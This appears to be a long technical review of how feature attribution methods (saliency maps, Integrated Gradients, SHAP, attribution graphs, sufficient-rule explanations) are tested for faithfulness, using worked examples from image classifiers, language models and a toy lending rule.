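| Map optimised for insertion | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.339 | 0.347 | 0.395 | 0.388 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.335 |
| Optimised map with the repair | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |

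The optimised maps had by far the highest insertion scores, and they kept about four-fifths of their score when the channels behind the original answer were switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels left every method's score almost unchanged (ρ around 0.995), so general damage to the network does not fully explain why the other methods' scores fell. Choosing an attribution method by its insertion score would therefore have meant choosing the one that depended least on the original computation.

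The experiment does not show that ordinary methods have this problem to the same degree. The ordinary methods tested all had a ρ between about 0.34 and 0.46, and the comparison did not include LIME or SHAP. The optimised maps also did badly at deletion, where Integrated Gradients did best despite being the worst at insertion. Shanklin and colleagues proved that this kind of reversal can occur in the corresponding tests on text.

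Another test used an all-black image, which contains no evidence for any category. The optimiser could change the image only by using a mask to mix the black with another plain colour. It targeted each category in turn, except the one the model already assigned to the black image. It got convolutional networks, the standard design for images, to name the target category in 92.8% to 100% of attempts, and a transformer in 99.5%. The shape of the mask alone was enough to produce the answer, so a high insertion score can come partly from patterns that the test itself adds to the image.

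Zhang and McMillan also compared the network's internal values on the partly restored images with those on the intact image. The optimised maps produced the largest average squared difference, 3.6 in VGG16's last block of features, compared with 0.57 for a variant of Grad-CAM. But Integrated Gradients changed the direction of the internal values more than the optimised maps did, with a similarity of 0.26 against 0.34, where 1 means the same direction. Images restored in the order given by Integrated Gradients rarely produced the original answer, so a large difference in internal values is not enough to show that the network reached that answer by a different route.

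Their proposed repair, ClipGrad, cancels any part of the optimiser's adjustment that would push an internal value further from its value on the intact image. The strictest version brought ρ down to the level of ordinary methods, cut success on the black image to 0.1%, and still scored higher on insertion than any ordinary method they tested on these photographs. One check is not enough, because a looser version had an acceptable ρ of 0.424 on VGG16 but could still get the black image classified as 95.2% of the requested categories.

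ρ depends heavily on the experimental setup. At VGG16's last layer, Grad-CAM's ρ was 0.25 when Zhang and McMillan switched off channels until a quarter of the original confidence remained, and 0.52 when they stopped at three-quarters. The optimised maps ranked worst at every layer and stopping point they tried, but no value of ρ separates faithful maps from unfaithful ones. On the transformer, where they hid parts of the image instead of switching off channels, ρ did not distinguish the optimised maps from those of two established methods. Switching off channels can also put the network in a state that no real image would produce. Zhang and McMillan therefore present ρ as a way to rank methods, not to certify them as faithful.

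A map with a low ρ would still not describe how the network computes its output. A low ρ shows that the highlighted pixels work through certain channels, but not what those channels detect or how the network combines them. Because ρ also depends on the network's internals, a method with implementation invariance could give the same map for two equivalent networks but get a low ρ on one and a high ρ on the other.

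### Networks that have learned nothing

An older kind of test changes the model instead of the input. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), reasoning that a method is useful for finding faults in a model only if its scores depend on what the model has learned. For a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. For a deep network, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in a single layer at a time, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a companion test, they trained a network on shuffled labels.

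Some heatmaps hardly change when a network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods whose maps were found not to depend on the model's weights or its training data. Both methods alter the gradient as it passes back through the network. Maps that don't depend on the weights cannot show what the trained network does, even if they outline the object well.

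Later work complicated this verdict. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that left the gradients unmodified produced different maps when the weights were randomized. For Integrated Gradients on an image network, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

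Passing shows that the scores depend on the weights, but random weights change the network's outputs as well as its internal process, so a method that uses only outputs can pass easily. Isolating the effect of the internal process would require rewriting a network without changing its outputs, as in the experiment with the two cancelling neurons. A method with implementation invariance always gives the same scores before and after such a change.

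Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, see the 2018 results as part of a wider problem. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues showed something similar with BERT, a language model. They gave it random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and found internal patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal values could also predict this better than chance.

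That demonstration did not involve attribution scores, for which Méloux and colleagues rely on the 2018 tests. Scores for a random network can still be correct, because the network computes some function of its input and its gradient accurately describes the slopes of that function. However, a sensible-looking map is not evidence that the network has learned something sensible.

Their theoretical diagnosis applies more directly. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if different values of it would lead to different observations:

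θ ≠ θ′ implies P(θ) ≠ P(θ′)

where θ stands for the explanation and P(θ) for the observations one would expect if it were true. Programs A and B break this condition, since they are different explanations of the same outputs, and more observations of the outputs would not help. Méloux and colleagues add that looking inside does not automatically solve the problem. Large networks often contain several redundant routes, each sufficient for the same behaviour, and researchers have found incompatible accounts of the same network that all fit. This also makes the kind of explanation that Kästner and Crook want harder to establish.

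They recommend, at a minimum, running every method on a copy of the network with random weights and counting only the part of each result that exceeds the copy's. They call this a very low bar. For classifiers trained on internal values, this check removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) randomized the data instead of the weights. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on 20-token sequences, such as random strings of full stops and commas, with randomly assigned labels. Each of the three datasets had 8,000 training sequences and 1,000 test sequences. Since there was nothing to learn, the models did no better than chance, and no position or token should have stood out. Kamp and colleagues trained each model ten times from different random starting points and recorded which token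 each of six attribution methods ranked highest.

Kamp and colleagues measured the methods' position bias on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that a method ranks each position highest equally often. With full stops and commas on ModernBERT, the plain gradient scored 0.66 and strongly favoured the first position, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.16 and LIME 0.07. Averaged over methods, ModernBERT had no more position bias than BERT on any of the three datasets (0.06 against 0.30 on one of them), but it had more bias towards particular tokens on all three.

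Two standard tests of output faithfulness did not detect the gradient method's heavy bias. Removing the top token, or keeping only that token, barely changed the models' outputs for any method, so the gradient looked no worse than the rest.

The biases were smaller on a realistic task, detecting whether a text describes causes and effects. Kamp and colleagues presented each text's three sentences in all six orders, so an unbiased method should select each position equally often. The models classified nearly every text correctly. The scores for BERT slightly favoured the last sentence, while LIME on ModernBERT had almost no bias (0.01) for texts that described causes.

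The experiment by Kamp and colleagues shows that the top-ranked token may reflect its place in the text, even when that place has nothing to do with the task. They conclude that this bias probably comes from the attribution methods and not from the models, because the data had no positional bias. But a model can also become sensitive to position through its earlier training or its random starting point, so the plain gradient may have been correct in giving the first token the steepest slope. The methods gave different results for the same model, but they measure different quantities, so the difference does not show whether the bias came from the methods or the model.

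### Rules that the experimenter planted

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by giving the model a rule, so they know in advance which features should score highest. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, November 2026) did this with a new type of language model that writes no text and returns only a probability for each permitted answer. The models read short medical notes about minor complaints, with instructions to classify a case as an emergency if the note contained a code word such as "saffron". Some instructions named two or three code words, and either any one of them was enough or, for some pairs, both had to appear.

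Delaunay first checked that a model followed the rule and then looked at the words with the highest scores. Precision here is the share of those words that were code words, averaged over six models:

| Rule | Removing one word at a time | LIME | Shapley methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Either of two | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Any of three | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97–0.99 |
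| Both of two | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |

Removing one word at a time fails when either of two code words is enough to trigger the rule, because the remaining one still triggers it and the probability hardly changes. LIME probably has a milder form of the same problem, since it gives the most weight to samples that keep most of the words. Shapley methods also count the cases in which the other code words are already gone. But they don't show whether the rule needs both code words or only one, because the two words get equal credit either way.

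Methods that remove words in combination also did better on ordinary tasks. Delaunay used 40 synthetic emergency notes and 60 pairs of sentences, for which the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from the other. Each explanation drew on 512 combinations of words. Across six models, removing the words identified by Shapley methods reduced the model's confidence significantly more than removing the words identified by testing one word at a time. LIME did about as well as the Shapley methods, and slightly better on one measure.

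For example, one note described a patient with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and the model put the probability of an emergency at 0.987. Since several words pointed to a stroke, removing any one of them lowered the probability by less than 0.01. The method that removes single words therefore ranked "minutes" first and put "glasses" and "arrived" in its top five. LIME's top three were "droop", "slurred" and "sudden". KernelSHAP ranked "slurred" first but put "ambulance" second.

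Removing single words was the worst method for finding which words affected the output, but it did best when Delaunay compared each method's top words with those that people had marked as relevant. On one of the smaller models, 59% of the method's top words in the sentence pairs matched the human highlights, compared with 57% for both LIME and KernelSHAP. An evaluation based on what looks right to people would therefore have slightly favoured it.

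All of this evidence concerns the words' influence on the output, because Delaunay's tests removed words and recorded probabilities without examining the models' internal values. The audit also measured how closely a sum of word scores matched the model's outputs across the sampled combinations of words. On one version of the sentence task, the median fit was 0.028 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The scores could identify the words that mattered even though adding up the words' separate effects barely described how the model combined them.

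## Scores for internal parts and intermediate steps

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data. Input scores could not show which, because "Dallas" and "capital" would probably score highly either way, and "Texas" would have no score because it is not in the prompt.

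Researchers can look for the missing step by scoring units inside the network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adapts Integrated Gradients for this purpose. For a unit whose value on the current input is v, the score is

v × ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂v (with the unit set to αv) dα

where m measures the output. Only this unit moves, from zero to its actual value.

With a = 3 and b = 2, the two programs from the last section have the same input scores, 15 and 10, but their internal scores differ because they have different parts. Program A computes the sum 5 and squares it. The slope of the square averages 5 as the sum rises from 0 to 5, so the sum scores 5 × 5 = 25. Program B adds up three terms, which score 9, 12 and 4.

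### Building an attribution graph

Before scoring the parts of a large network, researchers have to decide what the parts are. Language models have attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each word. A single neuron in an MLP layer typically responds to many unrelated things, so its score would mean little. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace these neurons with units that are easier to label.

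The researchers train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. The one for Haiku has 30 million units. They train it to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs with few units active at once. On average, 235 are active per token (a word or part of a word). Each unit takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The researchers call these units features, but "internal features" is clearer because they are parts of a network, not inputs. People label an internal feature by looking at texts that activate it, such as passages about Texas.

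On a smaller test model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's in only half of cases, on prompts that the original got right without being very confident. For each prompt, the researchers correct the substitute by adding *error nodes* that supply the difference and by copying the original model's attention patterns. The corrected substitute reproduces the original output exactly, but only because the error nodes make up for whatever the transcoder fails to capture, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains.

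With attention fixed, the total input to each internal feature is a weighted sum. The link from feature s to feature t gets the score

A(s → t) = activity of s × weight from s to t

and the scores of all links into t add up to its total input. This is the arithmetic of the bank's points formula, with zero as the reference.

A short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. They make all link strengths positive and scale them so that the links into each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting table, A² gives the strength of routes with two links, A³ of routes with three, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

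A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Dropping the nodes with little influence on the output typically removes nine-tenths of them while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%. The researchers then group related internal features by hand, for example several that respond to Texas. *ADAG* (2026) automates the description of such groups and tests this on questions about state capitals.

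### Testing the Texas step

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to the Dallas prompt. The graph contains a route from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to promote "say Austin". The paper concludes that this two-step route operates alongside a shortcut, so both original guesses were incomplete.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it by changing values inside Haiku. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". The researchers then suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

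The swap is good evidence that an internal representation of the state affects the answer, but it doesn't show how much of the original answer came through that representation rather than through the shortcut. Some of the agreement between the graph and the suppression tests is automatic, because the procedure holds earlier layers at values that guarantee the predicted direct effects in those layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

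According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), a key benefit of describing a mechanism is that it helps people intervene, as in the swap to California. Scores for the words "Dallas" and "capital" would not have shown which internal values to change. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also puts input attribution and mechanistic methods in separate categories.

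### What the graphs leave out

Copying the attention patterns simplifies the arithmetic, but it leaves out why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph links this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended there because the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt". An input score for "Sally" would have been about as informative. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the position of option B without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

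Error nodes cause a different gap because nothing leads into them. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request.

The graphs also normally show only active features, although an inactive one can matter. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. Explaining why it makes up an answer may require knowing why those features were inactive.

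Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The labels given to features can also be wrong. In a study of how Haiku adds two-digit numbers, Ameisen and colleagues initially thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They could correct this by checking every possible sum, but researchers can't check every possible input for a feature related to refusals.

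### Completeness and faithfulness

Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The *completeness score* is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from something other than error nodes. The *replacement score* is stricter and counts only influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output. If a fifth of the input at each of two successive steps comes from error nodes, the completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

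In a representative graph from the 2025 work, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports scores of about 0.95 and 0.8 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reports averages of 0.902 and 0.617 over 100 prompts for its best design, with more than a third of the influence on the output still beginning in error nodes. These figures come from different models and prompts, so they do not show a trend.

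A substitute model could score highly and still work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the two work alike, which they call *mechanistic faithfulness*, by making the same changes in both models. The estimated influence of one internal feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first. One layer after a change, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The graphs therefore seem more reliable about neighbouring steps than about long chains of steps.

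*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a preliminary note, shows how a transcoder, a substitute for the original network, can get the right outputs by the wrong method. The original network computes the absolute value of each number separately. When one example appeared repeatedly in the training data, the transcoder learned a unit for that example, even though the original network had memorised nothing. Penalising differences between the slopes of the two models removed the memorised unit in this toy case. Olah also notes that a transcoder has limited room to diverge because it must match the original layer by layer.

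A cross-layer transcoder has more room to misrepresent a network's intermediate steps because its early units can contribute directly to later layers. In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed that, in a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew, the transcoder replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same behaviour. Common training penalties encourage this. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty depends on the combined length of a unit's contributions to all layers, and four equal contributions at right angles have a combined length only twice that of one. Extending an active early unit to later layers can therefore add less to the penalty than activating new units there.

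On the Dallas prompt, this error would produce a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" and hide the intermediate step, Texas. It doesn't cast doubt on the Texas step that the researchers found and tested. But because this error can occur, a short graph is not enough to conclude that a model memorised its answer.

Other groups have built their own versions of the method, which have reproduced many of the original findings, according to the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. That makes a mistake in Anthropic's software less likely, but versions that share a training penalty could also share its bias. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP blocks of an image generator with transcoders, obtained qualitatively the same pictures, and judged the transcoders faithful enough for tracing circuits. But matching outputs are not enough to show that the internal computation is the same, as Programs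 A and B illustrate.

Scores for internal parts also need a reference. *FlyHack* (2026) scored connections in a model of the fly's visual system and compared the scores with the effects of replacing each connection's signal with its average. A gradient-based method had an average rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects when it used the same average as its reference, but only 0.126 when it used zero. Even with a matching reference, Integrated Gradients reached a correlation of only 0.118 for one of the model's behaviours in a test that used signals from a contrasting input.

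### SHAP on the features of a sparse autoencoder

SHAP can also score internal features, but its scores may then explain something other than the language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on a *sparse autoencoder* in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal values in terms of many features, few of which are active at once. The one they used had 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small.

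They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They then scored each feature's contribution to each classifier's output using SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies the gradient by the difference from the reference. For comparison, they raised the value of each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and these changes. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

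| Classifier | What supplied the scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient method | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Classifier's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural | Gradient method | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural | Classifier's own weights | −0.011 | (not applicable) |

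Xie and Al-Moubayed count four of eight tests as surviving for the linear classifier and two of seven for the neural one. Three of the linear classifier's four successes are one result, because the three attribution methods are the same calculation on a linear model. None of the associations survived a further check that repeatedly drew random samples of 20 features.

On the neural classifier, the three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the measured effects. Agreement between the methods was therefore poor evidence that they had found the features that mattered in GPT-2.

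SHAP may still have calculated its scores correctly, because it explained the classifiers, while the intervention changed GPT-2, which may use the same features differently. For the linear classifier, the Shapley values were exact. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because researchers want to learn about the language model, but it cannot distinguish an error in attribution from a difference between the classifier and GPT-2.

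They also edited sentences to change the sentiment at a known place. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP distinguished the affected features from others with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the score was 0.520, even though GPT-2's preference had moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so there was usually a change to detect. They suggest that SHAP did worse on deletions because a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Attribution graphs have a similar problem with inactive features.

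### Training a model so that its scores hold

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations fail because ordinary training never prepares a model for the changes that the explanations describe. It sets two conditions for a faithful attribution, agreement and validity. Roughly, agreement means that the scores match what happens when someone makes the change, and validity means that the model can process the change meaningfully.

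Steerling-8B is trained to fill in masked tokens, so it learns that a mask means "no information here". Masking a word therefore removes it without giving the model a kind of input it has never seen. In an ordinary model, grey pixels and blank form fields may lack this meaning and create unfamiliar inputs. However, training with masks does not guarantee that Steerling-8B computes its answer in the same way with and without a word, so pathway rerouting could still occur.

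The other main change is a layer of concepts just before the output. The researchers built a library of over 33,000 concepts and used it to label more than a trillion tokens of text. The model's score for each possible next token is the exact sum of contributions from these concepts and from a remainder the labels do not cover. People can strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the output changes.

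Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

The exact sum covers only the last stage. If Steerling-8B answered the Dallas question, its concept scores might include Texas, but they would not show how the model got from Dallas to Texas, because that happens in the layers before the concepts. The scores would be exact in the same sense as the bank's −88 points for income, provided the concept labelled "Texas" really represents Texas.

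### Agents

An AI agent can take many steps to complete a task, using tools and updating its notes. Suppose an agent for an airline writes down the wrong travel date at its third step and books the wrong flight at its ninth. Input scores for the ninth step might correctly highlight the date in the agent's notes, but someone would have to go back to the third step to find the mistake.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution with records of agents' steps on 50 airline tasks and 33 web tasks. Another language model read each record, without knowing whether the agent had succeeded, and marked six kinds of fault. On the airline tasks, it found errors in keeping track of the situation in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of runs with such an error and 73.5% of runs without one. These percentages correspond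 to 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper elsewhere reports 28 and 22, so the exact figures are uncertain.

On the web tasks, poor tool choices appeared in 48.4% of failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones. If tool choice were unrelated to success, there would still be a 29% chance that both successful runs had no poor tool choices.

Chaduvula and colleagues trained a simple model to predict success on the airline tasks from the six fault marks, then applied SHAP to that model. Misunderstanding the user's goal had the largest average score (0.473), followed by losing track of the situation (0.422) and using tools incorrectly (0.415). A high score does not necessarily mean that a fault causes failure, because incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs.

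Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can summarise which faults go with failure across many runs but cannot reliably locate the fault in a particular run. But the comparison was lopsided, because they never used SHAP to explain the agent's own decisions, and six yes-or-no marks contain no information about which step went wrong. They acknowledge that scores for individual steps could help if they came with the agent's available actions and current information.

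The records show only what the agent did and wrote, and the judge's marks correlate with failure without showing what caused it. To test what caused the failure in the airline example, one could rerun the task from the third step several times, with and without correcting the date. If the agent booked the right flight every time with the correction and kept booking the wrong one without it, the early mistake would be the likely cause.

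## Whether the scores state the rule behind a decision

A model's decision rule depends only on its outputs, so scores that ignore its internal process could still describe the rule. But a very small example shows that they don't always do so.

Suppose a lender records whether an applicant has a steady income (x₁) and a clean repayment record (x₂), using 1 for yes and 0 for no. The lender's rule might require both, accept either, or output their average.

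| Conditions met | Both required | Either is enough | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Record only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Our applicant meets both conditions, and the reference person meets neither. To get the Shapley values, we add the conditions in both orders and average what each one adds. If the lender requires both, the first condition adds 0 and the second adds 1. If either is enough, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Under the averaging rule, each adds ½. Each condition comes first in one order and second in the other, so it scores ½ under all three rules.

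Integrated Gradients also needs outputs for values between 0 and 1, so we extend the rules to x₁x₂, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2. Along the straight path from the reference, x₁ and x₂ both equal α, and the slopes for x₁ are α, 1 − α and ½. Each slope averages ½ as α goes from 0 to 1. The same is true for x₂, so all the scores are ½ again.

An applicant who receives these attribution scores cannot tell what a missed repayment would do. They would lose the loan under the first rule, see no change under the second, and have their score halved under the third.

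This is partly due to the choice of reference. We could instead compare the applicant with a population in which all four combinations are equally common, and average the output over the conditions we treat as unknown.

| Rule | Average, nothing known | Average, one condition known | Both known | Score for each condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | ¼ | ½ | 1 | ½ × (¼ + ½) = ⅜ |
| Either is enough | ¾ | 1 | 1 | ½ × (¼ + 0) = ⅛ |
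| Average | ½ | ¾ | 1 | ½ × (¼ + ¼) = ¼ |

The scores now differ, so someone who knew that the lender used one of these three rules could work out which. Without that knowledge, they could not. For example, the formula

−½ + ¾x₁ + ¾x₂

also gives each condition ⅜. Its output for our applicant is 1 and its average output is ¼, just as when the lender requires both conditions. Since the two conditions play identical parts, each gets half of the gap between those numbers, whatever the rest of the rule looks like. If the lender approved anyone with a positive result from this formula, it would approve people who met only one condition. A score of ⅜ is therefore compatible with needing both conditions and with needing only one.

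### Sufficient rules and their contrastive counterparts

Some researchers describe decisions with logical conditions instead of scores. A *sufficient rule*, or abductive explanation, is a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. In symbols, a set of features S is sufficient for a model f and an applicant v if

f(x) = f(v) for every input x that has the same values as v on S

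"Smallest" means that dropping any feature from S would break the guarantee, so one decision can have several sufficient rules of different lengths. The contrastive counterpart is a smallest set of features for which changing only their values could change the output. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, it doesn't specify the new values.

| Rule | Sufficient for our applicant's output | Could change it |
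|---|---|---|
| Both required | Income and record together | Income; record |
| Either is enough | Income; record | Income and record together |
| Average | Income and record together | Income; record |

The sufficient rules and the contrastive sets determine each other. A rule guarantees the output only if it fixes at least one feature from every set that could change that output. The sufficient rules are therefore the smallest sets that share a feature with every contrastive set, and the reverse also holds. *Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in Communications of the ACM, traces this relationship to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faults.

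An applicant can learn from these rules whether a missed repayment would matter, but not whether the model requires both conditions or averages them, because in either case the output is 1 only when both conditions hold. A sufficient rule covers only the inputs that match it, so even a complete list of the sufficient rules for one applicant may leave much of the model's decision rule unknown.

### Decisive features that score zero

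If a feature appears in none of the sufficient rules for an output, this literature calls it *irrelevant* to that output. One might expect irrelevant features to score zero and relevant ones not to. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two yes-or-no features for which SHAP does the opposite. We can read its output as a surcharge on a loan's interest rate, in percentage points:

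| | Employed | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantor | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Guarantor | 1 | 1 |

Someone who is self-employed and has a guarantor pays a surcharge of 1 point. Having a guarantor is enough to set the surcharge at that level, and only losing the guarantor could change it, so self-employment is irrelevant.

If the four cases are equally common, the average surcharge is 0.75. It is 1 for people with a guarantor and 1.25 for the self-employed. The SHAP scores are then:

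- guarantor: ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0
- self-employment: ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

The guarantor's two contributions cancel, while the score for self-employment includes its effect on people without a guarantor, even though this applicant has one. An employed applicant with a guarantor would pay the same, but the scores make it look as if this applicant is paying more because of self-employment.

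The irrelevant feature's score can be arbitrarily large. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) set the two entries in the top row to 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, which gives the irrelevant feature a score of α and the other feature a score of 0. A decision-tree version predicts how many extra-curricular activities a student will take up. Being an honours student guarantees the prediction but scores 0, while having an urban home scores 0.083 and studying science scores −0.5.

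*Explainability is Not a Game* then changes only the tree's predictions for non-honours arts students. For the same honours student in science, honours status moves from the lowest-ranked feature to the highest. The article calls the reason inscrutable, but the change in the average prediction explains it. The average drops from 1.42 to 0.92, while the student's prediction is 1 in both trees. Learning that someone is an honours student therefore lowers the expected prediction in the first tree and raises it in the second.

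The problem also occurs with yes-or-no outputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) includes a function that outputs 1 if feature 4 is on along with exactly two of the other three features, and 0 otherwise. When all four are on, features 1 to 3 guarantee an output of 0 by themselves, so feature 4 is irrelevant. Yet its score is the largest in size, at 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. People often rank features by the size of their scores, which here would put the irrelevant feature first. Someone defending SHAP could reply that feature 4's positive score correctly suggests that it counted towards an output of 1.

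Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with such problems exist for any number of features above two or three. *Explainability is Not a Game* reports that, among all non-constant yes-or-no functions of four features, more than 99% give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score for some input, but only 1.9% give an irrelevant feature the largest score. Most of these functions look nothing like a lending rule, so the percentages do not show how often a lender's scores would mislead.

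### What the scores answer instead

One reply is that a SHAP score explains why an output differs from the average, not what rule produced it. This applicant's surcharge is 0.25 above the average. If we know nothing else about the applicant, learning that they are self-employed raises the surcharge we expect by 0.5. If we already know about the guarantor, it changes nothing. Self-employment's score of 0.25 is the average of these two effects. This is consistent with Shapley's condition that a feature which never adds anything gets zero, because self-employment does add something to the value function.

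This reply shows that the scores are coherent, but few applicants would ask how a stranger's expectations would change as the stranger learned facts about them in a random order. Sarpong and Commey give a more natural reading of SHAP with the independent rule, in which a score shows how the prediction would change if someone forced that feature to its baseline value. This reading is right for models without interactions but wrong in the surcharge example. Making the applicant employed changes nothing, although self-employment scores 0.25, and removing the guarantor raises the surcharge by half a point, although the guarantor scores 0.

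Researchers outside the group that produced the counterexamples have also asked what people can infer from the scores. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a doctor whose intuitive conclusions from SHAP values depend on assumptions about the model that may be false. The paper proposes issuing a card with the explanation so that the doctor can check them. This proposal defends SHAP only for users who know which conclusions the model supports. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), on explaining database query answers, accepts the criticism.

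Létoffé and colleagues also quote a defence of SHAP based on the claims that it has contributed to significant discoveries and that its original paper had over 34,000 citations by May 2025. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. Useful discoveries are better evidence than citations, but, as with the diabetes study, scores can prompt a discovery even if they misdescribe the model.

### Scores built from sufficient rules

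Marques-Silva and colleagues blame these failures on the value function, not on Shapley's way of dividing a total. They also reject value functions that use a single reference input. In the surcharge example, comparison with a reference person who is employed and has no guarantor would give the guarantor a score of 0.5 and self-employment a score of 1, so the irrelevant feature would still score higher.

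Their replacement does not average outputs. It checks whether the known features settle the output:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise

The rest of the Shapley calculation stays the same. If the applicant's features are fixed one at a time in a random order, a feature's corrected score is the probability that it is the one that makes the output impossible to change. Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same idea in 1954 to measure a voter's power by how often the voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

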